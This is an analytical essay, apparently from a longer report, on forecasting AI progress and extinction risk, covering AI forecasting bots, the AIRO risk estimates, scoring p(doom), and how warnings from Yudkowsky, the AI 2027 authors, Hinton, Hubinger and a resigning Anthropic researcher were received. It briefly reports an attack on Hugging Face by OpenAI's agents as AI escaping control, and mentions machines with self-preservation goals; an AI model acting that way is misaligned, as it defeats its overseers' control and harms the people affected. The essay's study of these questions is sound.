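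The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake in its first report with questions that depended on the panel's own future vote. It had asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and it reported the predicted shares as if they were probabilities. But if every member were certain that 20% of the panel would choose the fastest description, none of them would think it had a 20% chance of winning the vote. After readers complained, the institute revised the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

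### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting websites now also compare people with AI systems. Metaculus gives the same questions to forecasting bots and to professional forecasters with strong records. Most of the questions are about the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of the best bots trailed professional forecasters by 9 to 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that they are equally good, since a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team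 of all 274 bots, rather than just the ten best, lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the people and the models did not face identical conditions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Researchers do not yet know how quickly AI's accuracy declines on other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

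These systems have no academic credentials, though they have learned from a great deal of writing by people who do. Their success suggests that much of short-range forecasting consists of finding relevant information and weighing it consistently, which doesn't require a career in the subject.

### Asking AI about AI catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which Philip Tetlock is involved. Four leading AI models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, estimate the chance of various disasters, and AIRO publishes the median estimate. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with those of the expert panel.

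| An AI-caused catastrophe by | AIRO | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These estimates are not independent, because two companies built all four models and trained them on much of the same human writing. They may partly reflect the published debate about p(doom).

AIRO also covers much smaller disasters, starting, according to Harford, at the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to observe some of these and so check the forecasts. An event can meet a threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, and $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters on the panel already think a major AI-driven harm is more likely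 than not by 2050.

Any estimate of the risk of large disasters based on small ones depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow. If events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, disasters that kill at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, are 800,000 times rarer than those that kill at least a thousand. If events ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, the larger disasters are about 13,000 times rarer. The estimated risk of catastrophe is sixty times higher in the second case, and a few decades of small disasters might not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

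Small AI incidents may also have different causes from a large disaster. A record of criminals using AI to steal money could help predict a larger theft, but it would be of little use for predicting whether an AI that people can't control would kill them. A run of incidents in which AI agents escape control and do increasing damage would be a better guide, because the larger disaster would then be a bigger version of something people had already seen.

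### Why p(doom) is hard to score

Tetlock usually tests forecasts by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford says waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. The method fails even if everyone survives, because survival is very weak evidence about how accurate the forecasts were.

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, another gives 1%, and a reader finds them equally credible. The first forecast implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, and the second implies 99%. If humanity does survive, the odds in favour of the first person are multiplied by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so the reader's confidence in that person falls from 50% to about 48%. If both people repeated their forecasts every decade and humanity kept surviving, the odds against the first person would take about 240 years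 to reach ten to one.

If humanity survives the first decade, a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction in that decade would get a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecast of 1% would get 0.0001, where lower is better. Extinction would shift the odds tenfold towards the 10% forecast, but nobody would be alive to compare the two. Anyone comparing the scores will therefore find that the 1% forecast did better, even if 10% was the right estimate at the time.

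Questions about AI's abilities are much more informative. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so the result shifted the odds by that factor toward the experts' view of AI progress. A century of survival would shift the odds between the two people in the example by less. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives a factor of about 65, but the evidence is weaker than that because the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four results.

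### From short-range accuracy to long-range claims

AI researchers can forecast their field a year or two ahead better than the public can, so the norm's premise is too strong if it covers all forecasts about AI. The norm's defenders can reply that researchers did not clearly forecast better than simple trend extrapolation and missed several of the largest changes.

When AI researchers have been wrong recently, they have underestimated progress, whereas Herbert Simon overestimated it in 1957. Superforecasters, most of whom are not AI researchers, underestimated recent progress by more, so scientific restraint may not explain the errors. A simpler explanation is that many forecasters expected progress to return to the slower pace of earlier years. Todd says he made this mistake by choosing numbers halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024.

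The tournament's results don't support trusting the experts' 3% estimate for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-range questions with their estimates of long-range risks and found correlations that were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

This makes sense, because a forecast of extinction depends on whether people will keep control of AI as well as on how fast it will improve, and nobody has a scored record on the question of control. A forecaster who badly underestimated progress should still reconsider a low p(doom) if it depended on slow progress. AIRO gives a rough idea of how much. Its models' estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than they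 had forecast. The same increase would raise a superforecaster's 0.38% to about 0.54%, still far below 3%.

A short record justifies some trust in the same people's forecasts for next year, but their accuracy could decline quickly over longer periods. The institute will have better evidence in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions comes due, eight years after participants answered them. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

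## How predictors with and without credentials have been received

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction, so people who hear one often judge the person who made it. Critics have raised four main objections: the forecaster has no credentials, the forecaster's credentials are in the wrong field, the forecaster or their employer profits from alarm, and nobody could justify a probability of extinction. Critics who make only the last objection should make it as strongly against a Nobel laureate as against a blogger. If critics mention qualifications only when the speaker lacks them, they may be applying different standards to different speakers.

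### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, neither had academic standing in AI research. Yudkowsky has no degree, and Soares was a software engineer before he joined Yudkowsky's institute and became its president. They are confident that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but they decline to say when anyone will build one. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to predict where each molecule will end up.

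The book became a bestseller, and several people with high standing in other fields recommended it. They included Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre and said he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction.

Some reviewers were scornful. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, wrote in *The Atlantic* that the book made no scientific case for its claims. *The Atlantic* called people like Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots" in the headline, which implied that they were helping the companies they wanted to stop. *New Scientist* ran a headline saying that AI wasn't going to kill everyone, which is also a long-range forecast.

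Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2014 while he held a post at Oxford, and his best-known critic disputed his survey data. He got a more respectful reception than Yudkowsky and Soares did, but he had written about what would probably happen, while they wrote that everyone would die. Their reviewers may have been reacting to their certainty as much as to their lack of degrees.

### *AI 2027*

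Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company month by month. In March 2027 its AI can program as well as the best human programmers, and by the end of that year it has built a superintelligence. In one of the two endings, the company slows down and people keep control, and in the other, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

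The date in the title was roughly the year the group thought most likely, not their median, the year by which they gave an even chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 55% thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance by the end of 2029 is 45%, so the median falls in 2030 or later. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out. By late 2025 he had moved it to about 2030, which some critics treated as a retreat. By November 2026 the group again expected an AI to match a laboratory's research staff during 2027, though that is a slightly different milestone.

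Kokotajlo had not finished his doctorate in philosophy, and his co-author Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist. The group introduced itself mainly by its forecasting record. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written a scenario for the years through 2026 that proved fairly accurate, and another co-author, Eli Lifland, had led the rankings in a forecasting competition. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

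The best-known criticisms of *AI 2027* concerned its evidence. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem grounded in science. The blogger titotal found a serious problem in the group's calculations. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of METR's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and infinitely many doublings would take 50 months in total. The horizon becomes infinite within about four years whether it starts at one second or one hour, so present abilities hardly affect the date. The group accepted some of titotal's points and changed the model.

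A critic without credentials corrected a group of forecasters who also lacked them, and degrees played no part in the exchange. Defenders of the norm say criticism should work this way. The correction was possible because the group had published its calculations.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had clear credentials when they began to warn about extinction in 2023. Journalists called them "godfathers of AI", and Fortune used the title when it reported Bengio's warning about machines with their own "preservation goals". Journalists used the title to mark standing, whichever side the speaker took, and Yann LeCun also gets it when he disagrees with warnings. Angelo (2026) used it in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, which reported LeCun's complaint about predictions of mass unemployment.

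Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within about five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later, and critics also cited the prediction as evidence that inventing a technology doesn't qualify someone to forecast its effects. Meredith Whittaker, who had led protests at Google, criticised him for not supporting colleagues there who had spoken up about present harms.

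LeCun accused Hinton and Bengio of helping companies that wanted to restrict freely shared AI models. His objection concerned commercial interest, though he was not saying that either man would profit. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, LeCun also asked experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up, which led to an argument with Bengio on Facebook. LeCun apparently thought that many unworried experts had been silent, just as Dan Hendrycks thought many worried ones had been.

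### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

*Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reported that AI risk had faded from public conversation by early 2026. The subject returned on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives".

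Coxon also wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). He said he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, replied 83 minutes later that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. According to NDTV, he later added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI that improves itself.

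Other researchers agreed within two days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress terrifying but said he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

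More eminent people joined in. Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable figure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had helped found the study of AI safety and joined OpenAI's board the same week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with it within hours, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

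Coxon's remark about softened wording is direct testimony of self-censorship, but he named nobody, and Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) points out that no outsider can verify it. The replies confirm that some staff were very worried, but not that they had been hiding it, and Amodei had already given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believed. Senior people may have softened their tone more than they hid their opinions.

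### Why this warning spread

Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared it with earlier resignations by more senior people.

| Who resigned | When | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, joint head of a safety team at OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
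| Jacob Coxon, of Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Audiences did not listen mainly to credentials, or the order would be different. Lichtenberg thinks the public had become readier to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not good to build them rapidly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, adds that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown people a concrete example of AI escaping control. Hubinger's reply also mattered because a senior employee of the company had confirmed the warning instead of denying it.

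Lichtenberg's less comfortable explanation is an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy one another until the number of believers is a poor guide to the evidence. Suppose each person starts with even odds that a warning is sound and forms a private impression that is right two times in three. Two people endorse the warning in public. A third has an unfavourable impression, but combining it with the two favourable ones still gives odds of 2 × 2 × ½, or two to one, that the warning is sound. The third person therefore endorses it too, as does everyone after, whatever their own impressions, so these later endorsements add no information.

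A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The concept also describes the public better than it describes Hubinger or Wang, who had their own knowledge of the companies. But their endorsements were not independent, since people who work together hear the same arguments.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics said Coxon lacked experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact spent four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and had earlier spent years at OpenAI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely, defended Coxon's sincerity in the newsletter Interconnects and criticised people who had searched his personal life and account data for reasons to dismiss him.

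In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that Hubinger had left college only in 2019 and that neither man had worked for ten years. He also thought they had narrow expertise in AI safety and little in biology, infrastructure, government or the ways complex systems fail. This second objection is reasonable, because a forecast of extinction depends on all of those subjects. But hardly anyone would meet that standard, including people who say the risk is negligible.

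Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate marketing through fear. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) explains that people suspect marketing because a company that calls its product a threat to humanity also makes it sound all-powerful. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so he couldn't say the same, but telling investors that the company has no plan to control its future product seems an unlikely way to sell shares.

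Journalists also complained that Coxon offered no evidence. Forlini quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg, who said he had revealed no specific wrongdoing. Forlini wanted e-mails, examples of ignored warnings, or a law to support. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described his argument as more specific than the summaries suggested. Coxon had said that safety work at the companies was real but inadequate under competitive pressure, and that staff could see the danger but continued because they expected a rival to go faster. People can investigate that claim without first determining the odds of extinction.

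### Objections to any number

The data journalist Amanda Shendruk would reject a probability of extinction from anyone. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she lists figures from Altman (above 0%), Amodei (10% to 25%), Musk (10% to 30%), Hendrycks (above 80%) and Yudkowsky (above 95%), and calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that when a famous expert gives one, the expert's reputation takes the place of data, and that combining many baseless numbers only produces another. Her article is also an example of how easily a forecast changes when people repeat it, because she gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030 when he had written "within the next decade".

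Gold similarly argues that the public hears "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title as an expert's measurement, though he accepts that people can use probabilities to compare and update their beliefs. He would let researchers warn people and explain how things could go wrong, as long as they left out the number. Axios describes the same misunderstanding. People inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, but a passenger who heard that figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane.

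The economist Tim Harford asks what forecasts are for, and says that people also make them as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successes, though his methods worked poorly. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask what kind of machines would supply it. Laptops and game consoles mattered more to the company than total demand. Likewise, two people who agree on a 10% chance of extinction may disagree completely about what would cause it, and so about what to do.

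A warning without a number is harder to act on, though. As a compromise, Davila Montenegro proposes that editors say in the opening paragraphs whether a claim rests on an experiment, an expert's judgement or an imagined scenario, and keep words like "could" in the headline. Under this proposal, editors would also disclose the speaker's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity.

### Scientists who forecast safety

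Several critics of Hubinger's number made confident forecasts of their own. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the real danger comes from one narrow kind of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out, with hacking tools, few safety checks and no supervision for days. Newport said companies could stop building such systems and lose almost no income. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he also stated flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

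Lambert called it useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, but in the same essay he put the chance of complete extinction so low that it wasn't worth discussing. His reason is that he expects AI to speed up its own development much less than company researchers think, because people and organisations remain bottlenecks and models are still weak at intuition and creativity. He grants that those researchers have often been right about AI's abilities, but thinks working among like-minded people distorts their judgement. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) told readers that they shouldn't worry either, and that he was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

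The replies to these forecasts were milder. One reader answered Lambert's essay point by point, arguing that the Hugging Face attack had already demonstrated a loss of control, but didn't question Lambert's right to make a prediction. Commenters on Newport's essay directed most of their anger at the companies and the government. LeCun is an exception. When he worked at Meta, opponents brought up the company's commercial interest.

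Newport and Lambert could argue that people don't need special evidence to disbelieve an extraordinary claim, just as nobody demands a study from someone who doubts that a ghost haunts a house. That argument supports "I see no good reason to believe it" better than "they can't build it", which is a claim about what engineers will be able to do.

### Whether the standard shifts with the speaker

| Speakers | No credentials | Wrong field | Commercial interest | No number is justified |
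|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Open to it; reviewers also attacked their certainty | Open to it | Accused of helping companies' publicity | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Seldom central | Seldom central | Seldom central | Objections to the model and evidence |
| Hinton and Bengio | No | Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists | Accused of helping companies that want restrictions | Yes |
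| Coxon and Hubinger | Short careers | Narrow expertise | Anthropic's share sale | Yes, for Hubinger |
| LeCun, Newport and Lambert | Rare | Rare | LeCun's post at Meta | Rare |

Critics adapted their objections to the speaker. They could not call Hinton inexperienced, so they cited an old mistake of his. Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against AI companies, so a critic said they were unwittingly helping those companies. Someone who finds a reason to dismiss every warning may have decided to do so beforehand.

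The critics can reply that they objected to the claim all along and mentioned the speaker only because the speaker's authority made the claim more persuasive. Their record supports them, since their objections did not depend on the speaker being young or unqualified. Gold recommends the engineer Bryan Cantrill's criticism of Hubinger, but Cantrill had already argued against AI doom in a talk three years earlier (Cantrill (2023), in *Intelligence is not Enough*). In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected all estimates of the probability of extinction. LeCun dismissed the warnings of two people who had won the same prize as he had.

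Experience also matters more for some statements than for others. When Coxon described what his colleagues believed, it was fair to ask how long he had worked with them. But his argument that competition leads companies to cut corners would be just as good or bad if he had never worked there.

The closest comparison is between Hinton and Hubinger, who gave nearly the same figure on the same day. Harford mentions both and treats Hinton more kindly. But Harford was agreeing with Hinton's added remark that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hinton had also left Google three years earlier, while Hubinger was speaking about his own employer. So even in this comparison, the speakers differed in their words and interests as well as their standing.

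The other cases are harder to compare. Between Leike's resignation and Coxon's, AI became much more capable, agents attacked a real company, and data centres became a political issue. Coxon's claim was also blunter than Leike's complaint that safety came second to products. Five cases are far too few to separate the effect of credentials on reception from the effects of these other differences.

### Evidence about audiences

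CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published ten days after Coxon's post, found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. The poll can't show that Coxon caused the worry. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The September episode may have changed how much people talked about AI catastrophe more than it changed how many people feared it.

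The survey at Harvard University in March 2026 comes closer to measuring the effect of a warning, because the same people answered it before and after the event. Soares spoke about his book for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

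| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 40% to 60% | 60% to 80% |
| Mean chance | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. This split is about 3,700 times more likely if people who change their answer raise it 29 times in 35 than if they are equally likely to raise or lower it, so it is hard to attribute to chance. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it.

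*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* warns that some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study had no control group, and Soares is one of its two authors. His lack of academic standing evidently didn't prevent newcomers from taking him seriously, but he was speaking at Harvard, at an event that its science division helped to host, and the university's standing may have made him seem more credible.

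*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three randomised experiments on the effects of different headlines about AI, with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint, which Shendruk and Harford both repeat, that talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers. The experiments did not vary who gave the warning, so they don't test whether a predictor's credentials affect how people respond.

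In a classic experiment reported in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, articles attributed to trusted sources changed students' opinions roughly three times as often as the same articles attributed to distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Trust and expertise varied together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

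Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI extinction. Researchers could randomly attribute the same warning to a prizewinning professor, a young company researcher or a writer without a degree, and do the same with a forecast that AI will be safe. Readers would be applying a double standard if they discounted the unqualified speaker's warning but not the forecast of safety, and a single standard if they discounted both equally. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of the six groups, or about 9,600 in total, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points around 50%.
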